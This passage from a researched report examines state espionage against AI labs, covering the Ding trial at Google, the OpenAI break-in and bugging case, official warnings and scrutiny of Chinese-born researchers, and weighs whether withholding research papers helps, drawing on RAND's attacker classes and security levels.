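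| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors called trade secrets |

The two early figures were minimums, so the later total doesn't contradict them. After the verdict, the Justice Department referred to "more than two thousand pages", which matches the last row. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 files, apparently a mistake for 14,000 pages. The alleged secrets made up about a sixth of the pages.

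### The trial

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven, one for each category of secrets, and added seven counts of economic espionage. To prove the espionage counts, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

They relied mainly on what he did in late 2023. In slides for investors, he cited Chinese government policies on AI. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which offered money and other support to people who brought expertise from abroad. In his application, he wrote that his product would help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure. In a December memo, Zhisuan said it planned to sell to government agencies and universities. He had also met a state-owned company in Shanghai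 that was considering an investment, and he listed Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, as a possible customer.

Prosecutors compared dates to link the documents to the business. They told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

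His lawyers said that he had taken notes to help him remember his work, and that Google and the government were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. They told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". They also argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets. Google had described much of the technology in public patents, they said, and its confidentiality labels were so muddled that one document marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, which in their view showed that Google was doing little to keep them secret. They said the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent on building its data centres, so knowing how one part worked was worth little by itself.

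The defence's strongest point was that prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent the alleged secrets to anybody or opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors did show that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. They also said he had made a video for MiraclePlus in which he explained Google's technology and presented it as his own. An executive there watched the video, which is the nearest thing to a disclosure in the evidence.

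On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on charges of AI-related economic espionage and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

Judge Vince Chhabria had doubted that part of the case since at least April 2025, when he said at a hearing that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the charges go to trial anyway, ruling that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received the secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself,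 through an opportunity it offered.

After the verdict, the dispute was about timing. Ding had finished taking the 105 documents by April 2023, and nearly all the evidence connecting him with the Chinese state dated from that autumn or later. Prosecutors replied that he must have had the plan in mind months before he carried it out, which Judge Chhabria called "too great a leap". They also pointed to the download in December 2023, when Ding was clearly courting state bodies. Chhabria did not see how moving files Ding had already stolen could be a second theft, as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported.

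In June, Chhabria refused to order a new trial or to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial suggested that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, the evidence showed that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of this kind of intent.

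The result might have been different if Ding had approached state bodies a year earlier. In another case, the US Court of Appeals found it enough that a man with two turbine-parts businesses in China had sought money from local governments and told them how his plans fitted national policy.

An acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Still, they had an unusually full record. The FBI had searched Ding's home, devices and cloud accounts, and the jury saw private messages he exchanged with his business partners in 2022 and 2023. If a Chinese official had been directing him, this evidence might well have included some sign of it, though a careful official could have avoided leaving one.

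### The sentence and the sanctions

Ding faced up to 10 years in prison on each of the seven theft counts. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000.

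Ding was appealing his conviction by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, but they would have to show that a reasonable jury could have convicted him of espionage on the evidence it heard, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

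On 19 October, the State Department separately imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The department accused the five of taking part in or supporting a major theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It used a law that covers foreigners who engage in such thefts or benefit from them, so it didn't need the espionage convictions.

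The sanctions on MiraclePlus are somewhat at odds with what prosecutors had told the jury, which was that Ding deceived the firm as well as Google by inventing a reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him.

### What would have stopped him

Withholding papers would not have stopped Ding, because he took internal documents from Google's network. Nothing in the case suggests that Google ever meant to publish them.

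The case gives some support to keeping technical details secret. Google had already disclosed part of the technology in patents, yet the jury found trade secrets in all seven categories, so the details it left out of the patents were still valuable. If Google had published the 105 documents, every cloud company in China could have used them. Instead, one man had copies, and there is no evidence that he passed them on. At least for these documents, the loss was much more limited than the "nightly downloads" that Andreessen imagined.

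But critics of secrecy want labs to share research methods, and hardly any of them ask a company to publish the internal specifications of its chips. Google also had ordinary business reasons to keep these secret, and would have done so even if China had no AI industry. Prosecutors said that some of the blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

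Tighter access might have helped more. The indictment says that only employees whose work related to the secrets could see them, but the defence said 160,000 people could. The verdict doesn't settle which account is right, because the law asks only for reasonable measures, and a company can meet that test while leaving some documents open to most of its staff. If the defence was right, Google could have greatly reduced the number of possible thieves by restricting each document to the few hundred or few thousand people who needed it.

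Ding might have been one of those people, though. He worked on the software that joins chips together, and most of the files were about that work. Stricter limits would have kept him from documents outside his job, but not from the ones he used every day.

For those, Google had to rely on noticing what he did with them, and its records were detailed enough to reconstruct a year of copying once somebody looked. The obvious time to look was 8 December 2023, when an investigator knew that Ding had moved files to a personal account. A search of the older records that day would have revealed the rest, but Google accepted a signed promise instead. Checking an employee's past activity after a first violation takes little effort and doesn't slow research, so a lab could do it without adopting any of Aschenbrenner's harsher proposals.

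### Private ambition in a country that rewards it

Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media early in the case that it was unclear whether the Chinese government was directly involved, and that chip and software designs seemed more like trade secrets than national security secrets. The trial supported her first point, as the evidence did not show anyone from the government asking Ding for Google's files. He looked for a job, then for investors and then for customers, and turned to state bodies late, when he needed money and contracts.

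The Chinese state still made the theft more attractive. It ran talent programmes for people like Ding, encouraged companies to build AI infrastructure, and owned some of the most likely buyers for his product. A government that pays well for foreign know-how can expect some people to steal it without being told to. Whether or not any official knew where the designs came from, the state would have gained from a successful Zhisuan and Google would have lost the same documents.

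The difference matters more for deciding how much security a lab needs. Ding was an amateur, and the judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He still evaded Google's security for more than a year, and a trained intelligence officer would presumably do better. But ordinary measures would have caught Ding, and his case provides no evidence about whether sealed rooms or security clearances would stop a professional.

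The case is also a poor guide to how common such thefts are. Google caught Ding because he advertised his plans, and he could be tried because he was still in California when the FBI came. Somebody who copied the same documents for an intelligence service would have had no reason to pitch to investors, and might never have been caught or tried.

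## Other evidence that states are stealing AI research

A judge has thrown out Linwei Ding's conviction, which an FBI official had called the first for AI-related economic espionage. The other public evidence against foreign states comes from some unfinished court cases, many warnings from officials, and a 2023 break-in by a hacker whom nobody has publicly identified. Only the break-in clearly involved the kind of knowledge a research paper might contain.

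### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024. According to its article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

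The Times relied on two people familiar with the incident, and nobody has said publicly which discussions the hacker read. A forum thread could explain a training technique in full or only mention it, so outsiders can't tell how useful the stolen information was.

OpenAI told its employees about the hack in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company didn't disclose it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. OpenAI also saw no threat to national security because it believed he was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government.

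OpenAI may have been right that the hacker acted alone, but a company can't easily tell a lone hacker from one who sells to an intelligence service. The FBI is better able to find out, but OpenAI didn't ask it to. OpenAI also gave little weight to the stolen design details. By late 2024 the US government was treating unpublished AI methods as a national asset, and by that standard the theft might well have counted as a security matter.

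After the break-in, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He told Patel in their podcast interview that the official reason was that he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers, but that the company had also cited the memo. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed his account of its security. The dispute is not evidence of who the hacker was or where the stolen details went.

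### Court cases from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI called the FBI after its staff found a listening device on 30 September 2026, and dismissed the engineer it suspected, according to Lacsina in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. Someone wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in the executive conference room, where OpenAI's leaders discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there and had used an office software tool to ask where executives worked and met. They also say someone used a chatbot account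 linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. On 5 October he allegedly returned to the room and seemed to look behind the television. OpenAI's security staff say they found a second recorder that day in a bag that also held his wallet and ID.

If prosecutors can prove all this, they have a good case that he planted the device. They have less evidence about who he might have done it for. They allege that he had ties to the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting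 bug in office*).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and isn't charged with working for another country. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation. In early December prosecutors were still trying to find out what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

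In a case announced on 18 November, prosecutors brought a foreign-agent charge against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. They say the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him to gather information about employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article that draws on the Justice Department's account, reports that D'iu followed employees home and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. He also allegedly left a laptop near the company so his handlers could remotely collect information from people nearby. The FBI found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and notes on their strengths and weaknesses.

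If the charges are true, they are direct evidence that a state spied on an American technology company. But Palantir isn't a frontier lab, and the allegations don't concern methods for training models. Palantir's software is used in Ukraine, so Russia may have wanted military information.

In February 2026, the Justice Department charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets about mobile-phone processors from Google and other companies. It said they had sent some of the material to Iran, but it did not charge them with economic espionage. As in Ding's case, sending secrets abroad does not by itself prove that a thief meant to help a foreign government.

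Some insiders allegedly steal for companies in friendly countries. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three people, accusing them of stealing secrets about the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment, win more of TSMC's business. The same month Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The xAI allegations are closer to the theft of algorithmic secrets than the Palantir and Iran cases, but the supposed beneficiary was another American lab.

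### Suspicious approaches to staff

The best-known espionage allegation of 2026 has not led to charges. In November Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, admitted to an affair, and the company's board began an investigation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *What we know* (2026), the New York Times reported that US intelligence had determined that the woman, a Chinese business executive, was gathering information for Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the allegation a smear.

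The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) cites a CNN report that American agencies disagree about whether she was a trained intelligence officer or a private citizen the state had drawn in. Huang has told congressional leaders that he doesn't believe she was a spy. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* reported that Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think the company's secrets had been compromised, though the board has an obvious interest in saying so. The public has not seen the evidence for the agencies' reported conclusion.

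The Times investigation that IANS summarises also describes attempts to befriend lab employees. An engineer in Google's AI division said a woman approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get information, had nearly doubled in a year. A second person confirmed the engineer's story. The estimate, however, comes from one employee, and people who have just been warned about honey traps will probably report more of them.

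Before it sold shares to the public in November, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US financial regulator that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can face lawsuits for false statements in such filings, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But it doesn't establish that the applicants were after AI secrets. North Korea has placed many workers in Western companies under false names, mainly to collect their salaries.

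Anthropic's hiring shows that it takes the threat seriously. It hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The company was growing quickly throughout, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

### The official warnings of 2026

On 25 June, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that China had organised a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal Western secrets. He said the effort combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, and had been instrumental in China's rise (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

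Shedd once had access to classified intelligence, and there is plenty of evidence of Chinese theft in other industries. But his statement covers decades of spying on many kinds of technology. In it, he doesn't identify an AI method that China stole or show how much of China's progress in AI came from theft.

*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the hearing, describes their complaint that intelligence agencies do too little to protect private companies. Weak protection makes theft more likely, but it isn't evidence that a particular theft took place.

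The two main warnings in September were more specific. American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in an alert that the China General Technology Research Institute was paying for academic research on AI and other subjects on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, according to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (AsiaOne, 2026). China called the accusation "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*).

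MI5's alert is more useful than a general warning because it named an organisation and described how it worked, so universities can check their own records for its money. But the alert describes a spy agency commissioning research under cover, which isn't the same as stealing a company's secrets. The academics did the research for a funder, and MI5 suggested that they may not have known who it served.

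In November, after the Nvidia allegations, The Korea Daily reported that US authorities believed China was mobilising government agencies, companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. It cited a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That figure includes the ministry that runs China's police, so it is a poor guide to how many people are spying on AI labs. The FBI's director had said that Chinese state-backed hackers outnumber the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, but the newspaper reported this as a comparison with the whole American cybersecurity workforce.

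The newspaper's most detailed account of human spying involves photographs of a naval base and a list of Navy recruits. Most of its AI examples, such as Ding's files and the accusations of distillation, were already public.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which protects companies and universities that do classified work, identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, up from just over 2,700 in its previous report. But reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, according to IANS. The share of reports that the agency classed as real attempts therefore rose from 8 or 9% to about 13%. Spies may have become more active, or staff may have stopped reporting harmless contacts. The figures also cover the whole defence industry, so they don't show whether AI labs face more spying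 than they used to.

### Did the key breakthroughs leak to China?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within two years. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly confirmed case of China obtaining a frontier lab's training method through espionage. The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, and people who treat it as a success are relying on evidence of attempted thefts or thefts of other things.

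It hasn't been refuted either, because a lack of public reports is weak evidence when thefts are hard to detect. Suppose someone in 2024 thought there was a 50% chance of such a leak, and that a leak had a 20% chance of becoming public by the end of 2026. Hearing of none by then should lower their estimate only to about 44%. If a leak had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower it to about 17%.

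The cases that became public suggest that the chance of discovery is low. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's copying. The break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the press for more than a year. A competent intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch than Ding.

Outsiders can't tell from Chinese models whether China is stealing AI research. Chinese labs built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that such models were possible, but a capable lab could do that with its own research and a few hints. A lab that had stolen a better training method might also lack the chips to use it, so the theft might not show in its models. Aschenbrenner didn't list the breakthroughs he had in mind, so outsiders wouldn't know which ones to look for.

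Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China is weak evidence that stolen breakthroughs were not a major cause of China's progress. Its explanation of why Chinese labs were close behind leaves out break-ins, even though Anthropic wanted tougher American policies and so had a strong reason to mention stolen research if it thought theft was part of the explanation. Anthropic may not have known about thefts from other labs, or may not have wanted to discuss thefts from its own.

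### Reasons to hide theft and to exaggerate it

Companies that lose secrets risk alarming their customers and investors, and OpenAI kept quiet about its break-in until the press found out. Intelligence agencies don't want to reveal how they know about a foreign operation. Prosecutors can bring only the cases they are willing to argue in open court, and they may have become less active. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, six people told the Times. A fall in prosecutions now wouldn't necessarily mean that spies are stealing less.

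The same organisations can also gain from making the threat look bigger. Labs cite China when they ask for export controls or help with security, and agencies cite it when they ask for money and powers. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider thinks foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider sells intelligence about such threats, so he isn't a neutral source, though he may be right.

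News reports about AI theft can also leave out important facts. In December 2026, IANS described Ding's conviction for economic espionage without mentioning that the judge had overturned it in August.

Even the labs may have only a partial view. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that some executives complain that government help against spies is one-sided. Gekker and colleagues want the government to share classified threat intelligence with the labs, and want labs to have a dedicated channel for reporting incidents. If the body receiving those reports published yearly totals without naming the victims, outsiders could at least see whether known thefts were increasing.

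### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, urged the committee at the June hearing to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Magnier reports that Yang and others accepted the need to curb Chinese espionage but warned that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the United States less secure.

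The Justice Department had already tried a broad approach. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. MIT Technology Review went through the cases in December 2021:

- It found 77 cases with 148 defendants, and 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.
- Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage.
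- Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had failed to disclose links with China.
- About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

The low conviction rate doesn't mean that the other defendants were innocent, because some were abroad and some cases were still pending. But the programme was meant to catch spies, and it spent much of its effort on paperwork violations. When the department ended it, the official in charge said that it had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

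In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. This matters for AI because, according to the think tank MacroPolo, researchers who took their first degree in China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those who took theirs in the United States. If suspicion persuades some of them to leave for China, they will legally take with them much of the knowledge the security measures were meant to protect.

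Anyone who suspected only people of Chinese origin would also have missed the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI and the Russian accused of following Palantir's employees home.

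## Whether withholding papers helps when lab security is weak

Foreign states are trying to get secrets out of American technology companies, but outsiders don't know how often they succeed. A lab deciding whether to publish a method therefore has to guess the risk of theft. Withholding the paper gains the lab very little time if a spy is about to take the method anyway, but it may delay rivals until they discover the method themselves if no spy ever gets it.

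### The fastest route decides

A rival gets a method when the lab publishes it, when someone steals it, or when the rival's own researchers discover it, whichever comes first. Withholding the paper prevents only publication, so the lab gains the time between the date it would have published and the date of the theft or the rival's discovery, whichever is earlier.

Suppose, for example, that a lab could publish a new method two months after starting to use it. A successful thief would have the method in month 3, and the rival's own researchers would discover it in month 12.

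If the lab publishes, the rival has the method in month 2. If the lab withholds the paper and the theft succeeds, the rival has it in month 3, so the lab gains one month. If the theft fails, the rival doesn't have it until month 12, so the lab gains ten months. With an 80% chance that the theft succeeds, the expected gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 months. With a 20% chance, it is 8.2 months.

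With the same numbers, a lab that withholds the paper gains 5.4 months by improving security enough to cut the chance of theft from 80% to 20%, while a lab that publishes in month 2 gains nothing by stopping a theft in month 3. Withholding and security reinforce each other, so a lab that does only one wastes much of its effort.

If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a one-month delay cuts the rival's effective compute by about 8%, and a ten-month delay cuts it by more than half.

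A lab can also publish late. If it waits until month 6 in the same example, it gains one month if the theft succeeds and four months if the theft fails.

| Chance of theft | Expected gain from publishing in month 6 | Expected gain from never publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 3.4 months | 8.2 months |
| 50% | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |
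| 100% | 1 month | 1 month |

If the chance of theft is 80%, delaying publication by four months achieves more than half of what permanent secrecy would. If the chance is 20%, it achieves about two-fifths. A lab with poor security therefore has a fairly good case for publishing late but a weak case for withholding papers permanently.

All these results depend on the dates. If a thief already inside the lab's network takes the method in month 1, withholding the paper gains nothing. A rival can also shorten the wait legally by hiring one of the lab's researchers. If the researcher brings the method in month 7, withholding can gain at most five months, however good the lab's security is.

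Withholding a paper may also make theft more likely. A spy agency has no reason to risk an agent for a method it expects to read about next month.

### A thief gets less than a reader

In the example, a stolen method is as useful as a published one, but an actual thief may lack the practical knowledge that makes the method work.

Suppose a rival needs one month to get a published method working and four months for a stolen one. It would then be using the method in month 3 if the paper is published, or in month 7 if the method is withheld and stolen. If the rival would still have its own version working in month 12, withholding delays it by four months when the theft succeeds and nine when it fails. At an 80% chance of theft, including this setup time raises the expected delay from 2.8 months to 5. At 20%, the expected delay hardly changes, falling from 8.2 months to 8. The benefit of withholding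 therefore depends less on good security when stolen methods are harder to use.

Nobody has measured this difficulty, and it surely varies. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on a model's recipe in an hour's call, which would make the extra delay short for a skilled lab. A thief without the chips, data or engineers to use a recipe could still sell it to someone who has them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in their RAND report.

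A stolen method also tends to reach fewer people than a published one, since a spy agency might share it with only one favoured company. So withholding a paper may keep the method from weaker actors even when it barely slows the strongest.

Unfortunately, those weaker actors include friends. In the first example, a Canadian university that would never steal a method has to wait the full ten months, however good the lab's security is. But better security makes withholding the paper more effective against China, which is delayed by an expected 2.8 months if the chance of theft is 80% and 8.2 months if it is 20%.

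Weaker actors can use some kinds of methods more easily than others. A better way of training a model from scratch is of little use to a group without thousands of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more worried about methods that improve finished models, because a small team could apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download. Withholding those methods may keep a dangerous ability from people who could never break into a lab, though this is an argument about misuse more than espionage.

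### Five classes of attacker

The chance of theft depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, first set out in a 2024 report on protecting model weights.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
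| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many of the world's intelligence agencies | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's budget figures are approximate. A disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million to spend, but RAND puts insiders in the third class because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a well-funded criminal group. An insider already has access that an outside group would have to pay for.

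The main difference between the top two classes of operation is how much a state cares about the target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, but only a handful of fifth-class ones. A lab might face fourth-class operations today, and fifth-class ones if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's view of what AI will become.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, each of which should stop attackers in the category with the same number. Their wording is more cautious at the higher levels. They write that a lab at level 4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading states, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim a level 5 lab would stop most of those states' highest-priority operations.

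Security that stops most attacks can still fail against a determined state, because the state can try again. Suppose each attempt has only a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 64%. When a lab decides whether to withhold a paper, the relevant probability is that at least one attempt succeeds while the method is still valuable. This can be high even if nearly every attack fails.

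### What RAND's experts thought

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to work out what each class of attacker could do. Ten experts attended in person, and ten more filled in worksheets in their own time. They judged whether each class could use each route to a lab's secrets, and whether various defences would work. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and later asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

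The panel was small and RAND chose whom to invite. It included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research. It was therefore much better qualified to judge whether a spy would overhear a conversation than whether a rival could rebuild a training method from what was overheard.

The experts also rated what attackers could do, not how often they do it. RAND didn't inspect any lab's defences or estimate how many attacks succeed, so its scores can't provide the percentage the example needs. The scores are also a year and a half old, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to revisit them as AI improves.

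The study is still the most systematic account of how a method could leave a lab. It lists 44 attack routes in nine categories, from software flaws and compromised suppliers to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND had already listed 38 of them as threats to model weights. The other six are mostly ways of watching, overhearing or questioning people, or of learning from former employees. These routes matter for methods because a person can describe a method but can't recite a weights file several terabytes long.

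The experts thought some routes were open to every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, employees who fall for a trick and former employees who talk. Such attacks don't require much skill because they succeed mainly when the lab has made a mistake.

This makes withholding papers less likely to keep methods even from weaker actors. But an amateur who finds one exposed password won't necessarily reach a training method, and probably wouldn't recognise a valuable one. RAND also notes that real operations usually combine several routes. A state is much better at combining them, and has experts who can tell it what to look for. Weaker actors may steal something from a lab quite often and still rarely get the methods they most want.

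The experts were most worried about human sources. Some employees take bribes or give in to threats, and others say too much over dinner or in a conference talk. A lab has to limit what each person knows because better software can't stop these leaks. This is why RAND builds its higher security levels around need-to-know rules.

Researchers take laptops home, to conferences and to shared offices, where physical security is weaker and strangers can see their screens. An internal AI assistant that can search all of the company's code could also leak material by showing it to employees who do not have permission to read it.

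The experts disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and buildings that block radio signals. Several people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought it essential against states. The dispute was about whether protecting a company's secrets was worth the disruption, which depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. Nobody seriously disputed that strict security would be costly or that states could get past weaker defences.

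### How secure the labs are now

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading labs may already have the measures in levels 1 and 2, though they base this on an impression rather than a survey. If they are right, those labs should stop most lone professional hackers, but they don't meet the standard RAND considers necessary to stop one of their own researchers or a criminal group with $1 million. They could start on level 3 now, but levels 4 and 5 would take years of preparation.

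Protecting weights isn't enough to protect methods. At level 2 of its standard for weights, RAND recommends that a lab keep them on servers and off laptops, which removes many ways to steal them. A lab can't confine its methods that way, so RAND treats good weight security as a starting point and adds further measures for methods. Securing weights does help protect methods a little, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

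The labs' public promises are mostly about weights. Anthropic's plan for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which it described in a May 2025 report. The ASL-3 standard aims to protect weights well against most attackers, but Anthropic doesn't promise to keep out a leading state that has targeted it.

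Outsiders have questioned whether Anthropic meets even that standard. One critic pointed to people at partner companies who have physical access to the machines that run its models. An Anthropic employee replied that the company was well protected against such people, who aren't authorised to access the weights, but said he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its defences.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 of RAND's standard for weights. It thinks this will probably be necessary for models that could replace a lab's research staff, double the pace of AI progress, or substitute for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. But it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

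According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of the version of the policy that Anthropic announced in February, Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet its higher security standards alone, and cited RAND's view that robust protection of weights against states is "currently not possible". If labs can't robustly protect weights, which they can lock up on a few servers, they very likely can't protect methods either.

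Anthropic's actual promises for this stage are more modest. It will fund ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of the attention to insiders. In the recommendations for the industry, this attention extends to a company's chief executive.

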